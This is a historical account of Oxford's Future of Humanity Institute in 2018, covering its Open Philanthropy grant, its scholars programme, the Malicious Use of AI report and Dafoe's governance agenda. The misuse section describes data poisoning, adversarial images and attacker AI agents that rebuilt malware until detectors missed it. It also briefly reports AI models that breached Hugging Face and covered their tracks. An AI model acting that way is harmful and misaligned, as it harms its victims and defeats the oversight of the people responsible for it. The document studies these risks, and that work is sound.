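# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2018: the Open Philanthropy grant, the Malicious Use report and the year's other research

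## The institute, the grant and the new researchers

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. Its staff came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, biology and other fields to study humanity's long-term future, especially what might cut it short. In 2018 FHI received the largest donation in the faculty's history and used part of it to start a two-year programme for new researchers. That year its members also wrote or co-wrote four documents that people in the field still argue about.

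Most of the work started from the idea of existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its long-term potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died when it was set up.

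FHI called the broadest part of its research macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* described it as a search for the "crucial considerations" that shape what is at stake. AI governance is more concrete and covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, as distinct from the technical work of making it safe. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led FHI's AI governance group (GovAI) from 2017, defined the problem more narrowly in his lecture slides *Governing the AI Revolution*, as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that advanced AI turns out well.

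The main events of 2018 were these:

- **February:** FHI and several partner organisations publish a report on malicious uses of AI.
- **June:** Three FHI researchers release a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations.
- **July:** Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, makes its large award to FHI.
- **August:** Dafoe publishes a research agenda for AI governance.
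- **October:** The first research scholars start work, and Oxford announces the donation.
- **November:** Bostrom posts a draft of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on technologies that could devastate civilisation by default.

### From a three-year project to an AI institute

FHI began with enough money for three years, donated by James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. According to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom got a small portion of that gift after making his case to the university's development office.

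*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account of what followed. Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the institute since 2006, calls it an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. By his figures, Martin's school at Oxford gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million for research on the risk models that insurers share, and private donors gave about £760,000 before 2016. That makes roughly £4.2 million in eleven years, excluding some project grants. In the first years, the money paid for three researchers besides Bostrom. They felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes they took on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

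FHI at first treated artificial intelligence as one risk among several. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that far exceed human intelligence and why people might fail to control them. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, while Bostrom was still writing. In 2015, after the book came out, FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the same risks, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty. FHI launched its Governance of AI Program at the end of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018).

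The institute was still small. When Open Philanthropy (2017) made its first large grant to FHI, in March 2017, the institute took in and spent about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that arrived in unpredictable lumps. Its unrestricted reserves of £327,000 covered about four months of spending, so it was hard to offer anyone a job without first waiting to hear about a grant application. The Open Philanthropy grant was for £1,620,452, of which £1 million went into reserves and the rest was for junior staff.

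Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about FHI. The junior researchers seemed to get little attention from senior staff. A large share of the institute's best work came from Bostrom, who already had funding and chose to spend little time guiding others, so extra money might produce much less than a proportional increase in good work. The funder also thought FHI was short of policy experience and of technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology.

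### How the grant worked

Sixteen months later the same funder offered FHI about eight times as much. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Nick Beckstead, who had co-written an FHI report with Bostrom and others in 2014, investigated both grants for Open Philanthropy.

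Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists the grant's maximum as £13,428,434 over three years, while the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* gives it as "up to £13.3 million". Open Philanthropy committed £6 million of this up front, and FHI could get the rest only by hiring people.

Open Philanthropy then revised the amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021. It lists a total of $12,250,810 as committed, which is not necessarily what FHI spent. At the exchange rates of those years, the commitment comes to between £9 million and £10 million, or around 70 per cent of the ceiling.

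Even so, the grant was much larger than the Future of Humanity Institute's earlier funding. Spread evenly over three years, its ceiling came to nearly £4.5 million a year. FHI's budget was about £1 million at the start of 2017, and it expected to spend £1.3 million over that year. The up-front money alone, at £2 million a year, was more than either figure. The ceiling was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors had together given FHI in its first eleven years.

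The award covered three fields: risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and macrostrategy. Its largest items were an education and training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, and funding to keep and attract staff in biosecurity and GovAI. This partly explains why Open Philanthropy increased its support so sharply despite its doubts about scaling. People other than Bostrom would oversee most of the new posts, so the posts' value depended less on how he divided his attention.

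The Oxford Martin School announced the donation on 10 October 2018 in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*. In it, Bostrom compared humanity's technological capability to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the donation an apple for the foal.

Sandberg remembers this funding as "generous and unrestricted". That seems fair for research topics, since Open Philanthropy shared FHI's view of what mattered and left it wide freedom within the three fields. But the release of the money was tied to appointments, and FHI belonged to a faculty whose administrators had to process every hire. Though the condition must have looked like ordinary prudence to Open Philanthropy, it gave the faculty a good deal of power over a grant it had no particular stake in spending.

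### The Research Scholars Programme

FHI had never lacked applicants, but Sandberg complained that candidates for its jobs often cared about one narrow topic and had little interest in connecting it to anyone else's. Instead of continuing to look for researchers with broad interests, FHI decided to take people earlier in their careers and give them time to develop those interests. It did this through the Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led and which the 2018 grant paid for until 2021.

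Scholars got two-year contracts and a salary that rose with experience. They did not need a research record. Junior scholars typically had a first degree in a technical subject, while senior scholars had a doctorate or something close to it. On the application form, candidates listed questions they were curious about and projects they thought valuable, then sketched two projects in more detail and named their biggest worries about each. They did not have to follow these plans afterwards.

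The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* describes the programme's structure after its first two years. Scholars kept most of their time for their own work. Four times a year they could enter a six-week "project cycle" to work on one discrete question under a supervisor. In the second year they chose a major project of three to six months, with the emphasis on producing something useful. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and reviewed progress every quarter with an advisory board that the scholar had picked. Instead of doing research, scholars could advise a government or found an organisation, provided they had chosen the project by first considering its long-term consequences.

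About 150 people applied for the first cohort and nine started (6 per cent); about 250 applied for the second and ten started (4 per cent). The share who got offers was a little higher, because a few people declined. The managers planned to take eight in the third round. The programme drew partly on people the selectors already knew, but one selector recalled, without checking, that just under half of the successful candidates had been strangers to everyone on the committee.

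In 2020 the programme's manager collected comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars. They praised the freedom most, but several also found it the hardest part. One scholar with a mathematics background explained that in mathematics a supervisor had supplied the theorem, and a proof was either valid or it wasn't. At FHI the scholar had to choose among the methods of every discipline, with little experience in judging whether a paper was good or a pace reasonable. Others missed having senior people in their own subject, or a team with a common goal. One thought the programme had done much more for personal growth than for career or altruistic impact.

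The scholars were employees answering their own manager, for a text that would help to attract the next applicants, and answers from about eight of them are missing. All of this should make the answers more favourable, so the complaints probably deserve more weight than the praise. The complaints also closely resemble Open Philanthropy's reservation in 2017 that junior researchers were working without enough guidance. The advisers and supervised cycles were a partial remedy, but they weren't enough for some scholars, at least in the first two years.

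Ten scholars left the research scholars programme in the autumn of 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Three took jobs at FHI: Cassidy Nelson as acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk in AI safety, and Max Daniel as manager of the scholars programme. Carina Prunkl went to a postdoctoral post at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, and Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to do a doctorate at Oxford. Ashwin Acharya joined an American think tank on emerging technology. Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run a new organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics. The programme had quickly supplied FHI with staff it had struggled to find, but the list doesn't show whether these people would have done much the same without it.

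The scholars' published work is similarly hard to credit to the programme alone, since they wrote much of it with outsiders. Some helped write prominent papers, including "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), an influential paper on how a trained AI system might come to pursue a goal that its designers did not choose, and a 2020 paper in *Science* that estimated how well different restrictions had slowed the spread of COVID-19 in 41 countries.

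Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* records a further £1,298,023 in May 2020 to hire future scholars. In 2021, Open Philanthropy added $3,121,861 for the institute's early-career programmes.

FHI also began paying for doctorates in 2018. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight scholarships to students starting a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in the 2019–20 academic year. Applicants first had to win a place in an Oxford department, and FHI then chose among those the departments recommended. The winners received full funding, a desk at the institute and the chance to take part in the scholars programme. The scholarships put FHI in touch with students of law, engineering, medicine and zoology, which was useful because, by Sandberg's account, hiring a senior person from outside philosophy was nearly impossible.

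### The freeze and the unspent money

For about two years the expansion went as planned. FHI grew to around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, and its offices were at their fullest in October 2019. Sandberg describes desks in every conceivable space and research meetings with standing room only.

Sandberg says that the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, adding that it was occasionally relaxed through negotiation. GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level, before the 2018 grant.

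Sandberg says that "a large part" of the £13.4 million remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. He doesn't give a figure. The unspent money could include roughly £4 million that, by its own figures, Open Philanthropy never committed, presumably because the hires that would have released it did not happen. It could also include money that Open Philanthropy had committed but FHI could not spend on salaries. Since Sandberg treats the grant as a single sum of £13.3 million, it isn't possible to say how much of the shortfall was of either kind.

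Former staff put most of the blame on the faculty. They told Ough that the freezes seemed designed to stifle their work, and they had many complaints about the administration. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, so the faculty's side of the quarrel comes largely from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email system and once left the faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card. Each of these problems was minor, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, most of its people were not philosophers, and it cared little about the peer-reviewed papers by which philosophers judge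 each other.

FHI's management made things worse. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom, which he later showed to Ough. In it he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. Around the same time, FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff say the request was badly received. Sandberg concedes much of this, writing that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure with one that suited a bigger organisation.

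These admissions are more telling than the complaints, because they come from someone with every reason to blame the other side.

The Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests and more conventional academic habits, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. This also suggests that an institute could survive under the rules.

FHI also faced a scandal in its last years. In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had made racist claims about intelligence, along with an apology, after learning that someone else was about to release it. The university suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

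Oxford has said little about why it closed the institute. According to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell whose headline borrows a critic's phrase, a university spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The university told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI. Bostrom told Ough he had heard that the reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. He said he also asked whether the email had played a part, and the university told him it had not.

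## How AI could be misused: the February report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the first of the year's four documents, grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism discussed "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of FHI chaired the meeting with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a similar institute at Cambridge. The participants spent the first day on possible attacks and defences, and on the second a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. After another year of research and redrafting, the notes became the report, written by Brundage, Avin and colleagues.

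The Malicious Use report ran to 100 pages and had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. Seven authors listed FHI as an affiliation. Others worked at OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. A grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work, months before FHI's large Open Philanthropy grant. The authors admitted that they still disagreed about a good deal.

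The Malicious Use report covered only deliberate attempts to undermine the security of a person, group or society. It considered only technology that already existed in the laboratory or seemed plausible within five years, by early 2023. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and unintended harms, such as those caused by companies neglecting safety to win a race. It treated these threats as important but outside its scope.

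### Why AI would change attacks

The argument starts from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or technology can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A program that searches software for security flaws can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Much the same drone could deliver parcels or explosives. Researchers can't avoid the problem just by choosing benign projects, because many of the tasks people most want to automate have harmful versions.

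Brundage and colleagues then list the properties that make AI useful to attackers. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and attackers can often scale it up by adding computing power or making copies. At some tasks it can outperform any human. It also lets people act anonymously and from a distance, so someone who sends an autonomous weapon need not be present or see the victim. New methods spread quickly, because other programmers can often reproduce an algorithm within weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or change a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads a sign any human would recognise.

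The authors' first prediction from this was that existing threats would expand. Their main example was spear phishing, which means sending someone a fraudulent message tailored to them. Doing this well takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to pick a target, study the target's friends and colleagues, and write a plausible message.

Some invented figures show why cheaper labour matters. Suppose a tailored fraud takes a skilled person 40 hours at £50 an hour, so each attempt costs £2,000, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each success then costs £40,000 on average, and only victims with more than that to lose are worth attacking. Now suppose software cuts the person's time to two hours and the success rate stays the same. Each attempt costs £100 and each success £2,000, so many ordinary people become worth attacking.

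More people can also afford to attack. Someone with £2,000 could previously pay for one attempt, with a 5 per cent chance of success. The same money now buys 20 attempts and a 64 per cent chance that at least one works. All this assumes that defences stay the same. If better filters cut the success rate to one in 400, each success costs an average of £40,000 again.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted that AI would make people more willing to attack. It pointed out that even military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress, and inferred that removing the need to watch could have a large effect. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it shows that watching is distressing but not how many people it deters.

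The second prediction was that new kinds of attack would appear. Some would need abilities people lack, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a swarm. Others would exploit the AI systems potential victims had installed. If many robots ran identical software, one trick might make them all fail at once.

The third was that the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit a weakness in an AI system. Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attempts and a few careful ones. Automation reduces this trade-off, so the authors expected careful attacks to become common.

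### Three domains

They applied this reasoning to digital, physical and political security, with short fictional scenarios for each.

In the report's digital security scenario, Jackie manages a security robot whose manufacturer guarantees that nobody can hack it. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains. She sees an advertisement for a train set and opens an infected brochure, which gives the attackers her password and control of the robot. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also identified digital security as the area with the best prospects for defence. Large email providers already protected millions of people with their spam filters, and AI could relieve the shortage of skilled defenders. But relying on a few large providers makes a break-in at any one of them more damaging.

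The scenario for physical attacks is set in Berlin. A cleaning robot slips into a ministry, joins others of the same model and sweeps the corridors. When it recognises the finance minister, a hidden bomb goes off. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam but can't identify the buyer, who paid cash. The authors expected attackers to gain an advantage over defenders in the near term, because physical defences are expensive and an attack can happen anywhere. They saw manufacturers as one place to intervene, since a single company, DJI, then had about 70 per cent of the world market for consumer drones.

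In the political scenario, the malicious actor is the state. A man named Avinash, angry about corruption, posts rants online and buys materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. The next day a police officer arrives at his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. Authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but many could not afford to make much use of it. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence argued that AI would lower that cost. Its greater concern in democracies was forged video, and guilty people dismissing genuine recordings as forgeries. Face-swapped videos known as deepfakes began to spread online while the report was being written.

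### What to do, and what to publish

The four recommendations were mild:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits justify it.
- AI researchers should take dual use seriously, let possible misuse influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm.
- The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of the problem. One is red teaming, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems to find the weak points.
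- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses and the general public.

These recommendations seem uncontroversial. The report's discussion of openness was more contentious. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers, who normally published their methods and often their code, should sometimes delay or withhold results.

One option was risk assessment before publication. Researchers would consider how a new capability could be used if everyone had it, and decide how much to release. They could describe the result in general terms, outline the algorithm, or publish the full code with a trained model and instructions. The less they share, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to reproduce the work. The authors suggested software that imitates a particular person's voice as a case where full publication might be too risky.

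The Malicious Use report also described "central access", in which a company runs a system on its own computers and lets customers use it without seeing the code. The company can then forbid harmful uses and limit how fast customers can use the system. A third possibility was to share dangerous results only with organisations that had good security.

The Malicious Use report acknowledged that secrecy slows research and hinders legitimate users, including people working on defences. It warned companies against using security as an excuse to protect commercial advantage. Some people at the workshop thought the biggest threat was the concentration of power in a few AI organisations, which central access would make worse. The report also cited government export controls on cryptography as an example to avoid or follow only with great caution. Like AI, cryptography consists of algorithms, runs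 on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses.

Another objection is that the report was speculative. The blog post *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018) counted 38 pages on what could go wrong. The Malicious Use report presented its scenarios as illustrations of what was plausible, not as firm forecasts. Some experiments also supported its concerns, including an automated system that wrote personalised tweets and got many of the recipients to click on a link. But such experiments show only that a technique can work, not that criminals will find it cheaper than what they already do.

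Hundreds of news outlets covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, according to GovAI. The report's scenarios contain no usable instructions, and the experiments behind them were already public, which I think is the best reply to the worry that so much attention to misuse gives people ideas. Criminals also have more reason to follow new techniques than many of their potential victims do.

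In February 2019 OpenAI tested a version of the publication proposal. It announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. The company explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Three of the 2018 authors, Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were at OpenAI by then and contributed to the project.

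Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and thwarting reproducible science. OpenAI released larger versions of the model in May and August. Also in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica of the full model, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

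The absence of misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The replica is more informative. It suggests that when others can copy a model for $50,000, withholding it delays them by months at most. Later models cost far more to train, so secrecy could last longer. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, which was central access in practice, though the company also had commercial reasons for this.

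### The forecasts and the record

In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey they cited, 62 per cent of respondents at a security conference expected one within a year.

The evidence is now plentiful, and much of it comes from AI companies that run their models centrally and can see what customers do with them. Amodei and Clark later co-founded one of these companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A state spy, several unconnected criminals and a political activist using stolen access keys each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop highlighted another case from the report,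 in which Chinese undergraduates ran an operation producing tools to exploit software flaws.

This is good evidence for the prediction that existing threats would expand, but it isn't conclusive, since Anthropic chose the most notable cases and nobody knows how well the same people would have done without AI. In a broader study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that how well attackers orchestrated the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This sample still includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

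The change also came later than the report forecast. Its five-year period ended in early 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old, and the strongest evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred instead to the coming decade, and the forecast was on time by that standard.

Attacks have also become more autonomous. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. In November 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents. According to Mancini's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (2026), some of these systems work out which flaw a software update repaired and build an attack on it without human help. But Google still counted at least one human operator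 in the attacks at its current threat level, and in Anthropic's cases people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The British judgement has therefore narrowly held so far.

The clearest example of an attack through the victim's own AI is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that, by Binance's account, the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that these helped the intruders reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. A fake interview and a tampered download need no AI, so the new element was the exchange's own AI tool. The theft fits the second prediction well but is little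 evidence for the first, since it took months of preparation and the FBI blamed a North Korean group.

That accusation is also relevant to the forecast that attacks would become harder to trace. Anthropic reports that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an operation from its sophistication. But they still have other clues. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the American authorities named a culprit within about a week of the Binance theft. Anthropic itself linked one espionage campaign to a known Russian group.

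AI has helped with indiscriminate attacks as well as finely targeted ones. The Russian campaign was aimed at more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine, but one criminal in Anthropic's report searched 1.8 million phone apps for carelessly stored credentials and took whatever turned up.

The forecasts about physical attacks have less support. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, some of which involve weapons software. Writing such software is still far from building a robot that finds and kills a minister. Cheap drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but two armies are using them there, and the authors were especially worried about individuals and small groups.

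AI tools are now in political use, but their effects are uncertain. Anthropic found state propaganda institutions among its users, and it also found surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. In 2018, the Malicious Use report had already expressed doubt about how much automated accounts changed people's opinions. A company can't settle that question by looking at what its customers produce, because their output doesn't show what readers come to believe.

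The 2018 scenarios also omitted biological weapons, but by 2026 biological misuse was one of the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's report. The decision to leave out accidents looks like a bigger limitation now, too. In July 2026 OpenAI models breached the AI company Hugging Face. Mancini calls this the first case of OpenAI's models going rogue and covering their tracks. No human attacker directed them, so the incident falls outside the 2018 definition of malicious use.

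*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, and it is still too early to judge. It suggested that defences would probably win where the solutions were visible, needed little coordination and suited the people who had to pay for them. Governments and large companies would probably get protection first, while small firms and individuals would depend on the protection built into ordinary products. The report also suggested that manipulation of people would be harder to stop than attacks on machines, and that any balance would be short-lived.

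Some recent evidence suggests that AI favours attackers. The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in a company statement that the new attacks use no groundbreaking methods and mostly exploit known but unrepaired problems, with greater speed and scale. If he is right, a lot depends on how quickly defenders can make repairs, and AI can help with those too. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that helps make such repairs. Threat reports also cover the attacks that companies noticed, and contain little information about how many others failed because the defences worked.

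## Governing dangerous technology: Dafoe's agenda and Bostrom's hypothesis

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance*, a research agenda of about 50 pages, covers at length two subjects that the Malicious Use report had left out: accidents and races between companies. Dafoe first drafted it in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. Much of it consists of questions, because he wanted to draw political scientists, economists and others into a field that hardly anyone was working in.

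### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe opens with a scenario that he calls urgent but not implausible. A year from now, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a major effort would probably give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. Those areas might include hacking, persuasion, lie detection or AI research. The laboratory's staff expect breakthroughs but don't know which will come first, how to make the systems safe, or which plans for using them would be good for the world. Dafoe describes the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

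Dafoe calls the technology at stake transformative AI, meaning advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Some writers reserved the term for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, and others applied it to any disruption of an industry. Dafoe chose a definition between these two because hardly anyone would have recognised the first steam engines as revolutionary. He admitted that a broader definition might distract researchers from the largest effects.

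Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and explains them by comparing AI governance to building a new city. The technical landscape covers what is possible, which for a city depends on things like the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the groups with competing aims: developers, residents and businesses in the city, and companies, governments, researchers and the public in AI. Ideal governance corresponds to the city's master plan. It covers the laws and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate well enough to build them. Dafoe thought researchers had done the least work on this cluster.

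He lists four sources of catastrophe:

- Robust totalitarianism: lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to leaders, and help the leaders keep it.
- Great-power war: AI could give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, or speed up a crisis until people can no longer manage it.
- Misaligned superhuman AI: developers could build systems whose goals don't fully match human values, and humanity could go extinct or permanently lose much of what it values.
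- Erosion of values by competition: even without a sudden disaster, people might have to keep sacrificing what they care about to avoid falling behind their rivals.

Dafoe wrote the agenda for people who already prioritised extreme risks, and he cautioned that this focus did not mean such risks were likely or mattered more than ordinary ones. He also warned that the agenda covered topics outside his expertise, was neither short nor complete, and gave no strong advice about what to work on first. He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave AI roughly a 10 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task within a decade and a 25 per cent chance within two, but he did not consider such forecasts especially reliable.

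Dafoe suggested that good institutions might be close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four dangers. Whether this holds for misaligned AI depends on the cost of safety. He describes an easy view, on which preventing catastrophe adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of a system, a medium view, on which it adds 10 to 100 per cent, and a hard view, on which it adds more than 100 per cent.

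Suppose a laboratory is one month ahead of its rival in a two-year project. If safety work adds 2 per cent to the time, it takes about two weeks and the laboratory still finishes first. If it adds 50 per cent, it takes a year, and the laboratory has to skip it or lose. An agreement that binds both laboratories would remove this pressure. But on the view that safety is hard, an agreement only provides more time, and somebody still has to find a technical solution, so calling an agreement "sufficient" seems too strong.

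### Missing inputs and sudden progress

Governments can respond to new capabilities one by one if each arrives before the next, but they may get very little warning if many arrive together. Dafoe shows how such a jump could happen with a small formula in which progress equals MIN(X, Y, Z), the smallest of three inputs. He doesn't name the inputs, but they could be algorithms, data and computing power.

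If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0, and buying more computing power doesn't help. Finding the missing algorithm raises X to 1, and progress rises to 1 as well. Dafoe calls this an unjammed bottleneck. If X and Y are both 0 and Z is 1, the idle computing power is an "overhang", which becomes useful only once the other inputs arrive.

A larger stock allows a larger jump. With Y and Z at 10, raising X from 0 to 10 raises progress to 10. But progress jumps only if the missing input arrives quickly, as a new idea might. If X rises slowly over 20 years, so does progress. The formula assumes that no input can substitute for another, but developers can often make up for a weak algorithm with more computing power. Dafoe acknowledged that some history supports the sceptics, since technology has tended to advance gradually and unevenly.

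### Avoiding a race

If AI gives great power to whoever gets it first, companies and countries have a reason to neglect safety. Dafoe considered four kinds of international body that might restrain them. The mildest would set safety standards, and he thought it almost certainly worth creating. A stronger body would also check compliance and authorise sanctions against violators. A third could enforce the rules itself. The most powerful would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, like the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed for nuclear energy in 1946.

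Dafoe saw that governments would find it hard to agree on what counted as compliance, and harder to verify it. One reason he saw for hope was that China and the West got on fairly well compared with the rivals in earlier arms races. Relations have since worsened, and in October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of chips used to train advanced AI.

GovAI was still small when Dafoe wrote the agenda. In an 80,000 Hours interview that year, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he spoke of almost a dozen people. GovAI (2018) thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for their support. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became a non-profit that does policy research and trains newcomers through fellowships. Dafoe went to the AI company DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel, whom he thanks in the agenda, took over as director.

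Researchers elsewhere have since taken up several of his questions. Dafoe had pointed out that dictators have historically needed the consent of their officers, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might use AI to seize power, even in a democracy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues raised a concern close to Dafoe's worry about competition, arguing that people could gradually lose their influence over economies and governments as AI replaces their labour, without any AI system staging a takeover. Both works consist mainly of argument. The systems for monitoring dissidents that Anthropic found provide some direct evidence on surveillance.

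### The urn of inventions

Bostrom posted his working paper on dangerous technology in November 2018, about three months after Dafoe released the agenda. He discussed the paper at the TED conference in 2019, and the journal *Global Policy* published a revised version, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that November. Bostrom kept the wording of the hypothesis, so most criticism of the draft also applies to the article.

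Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it has drawn it, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

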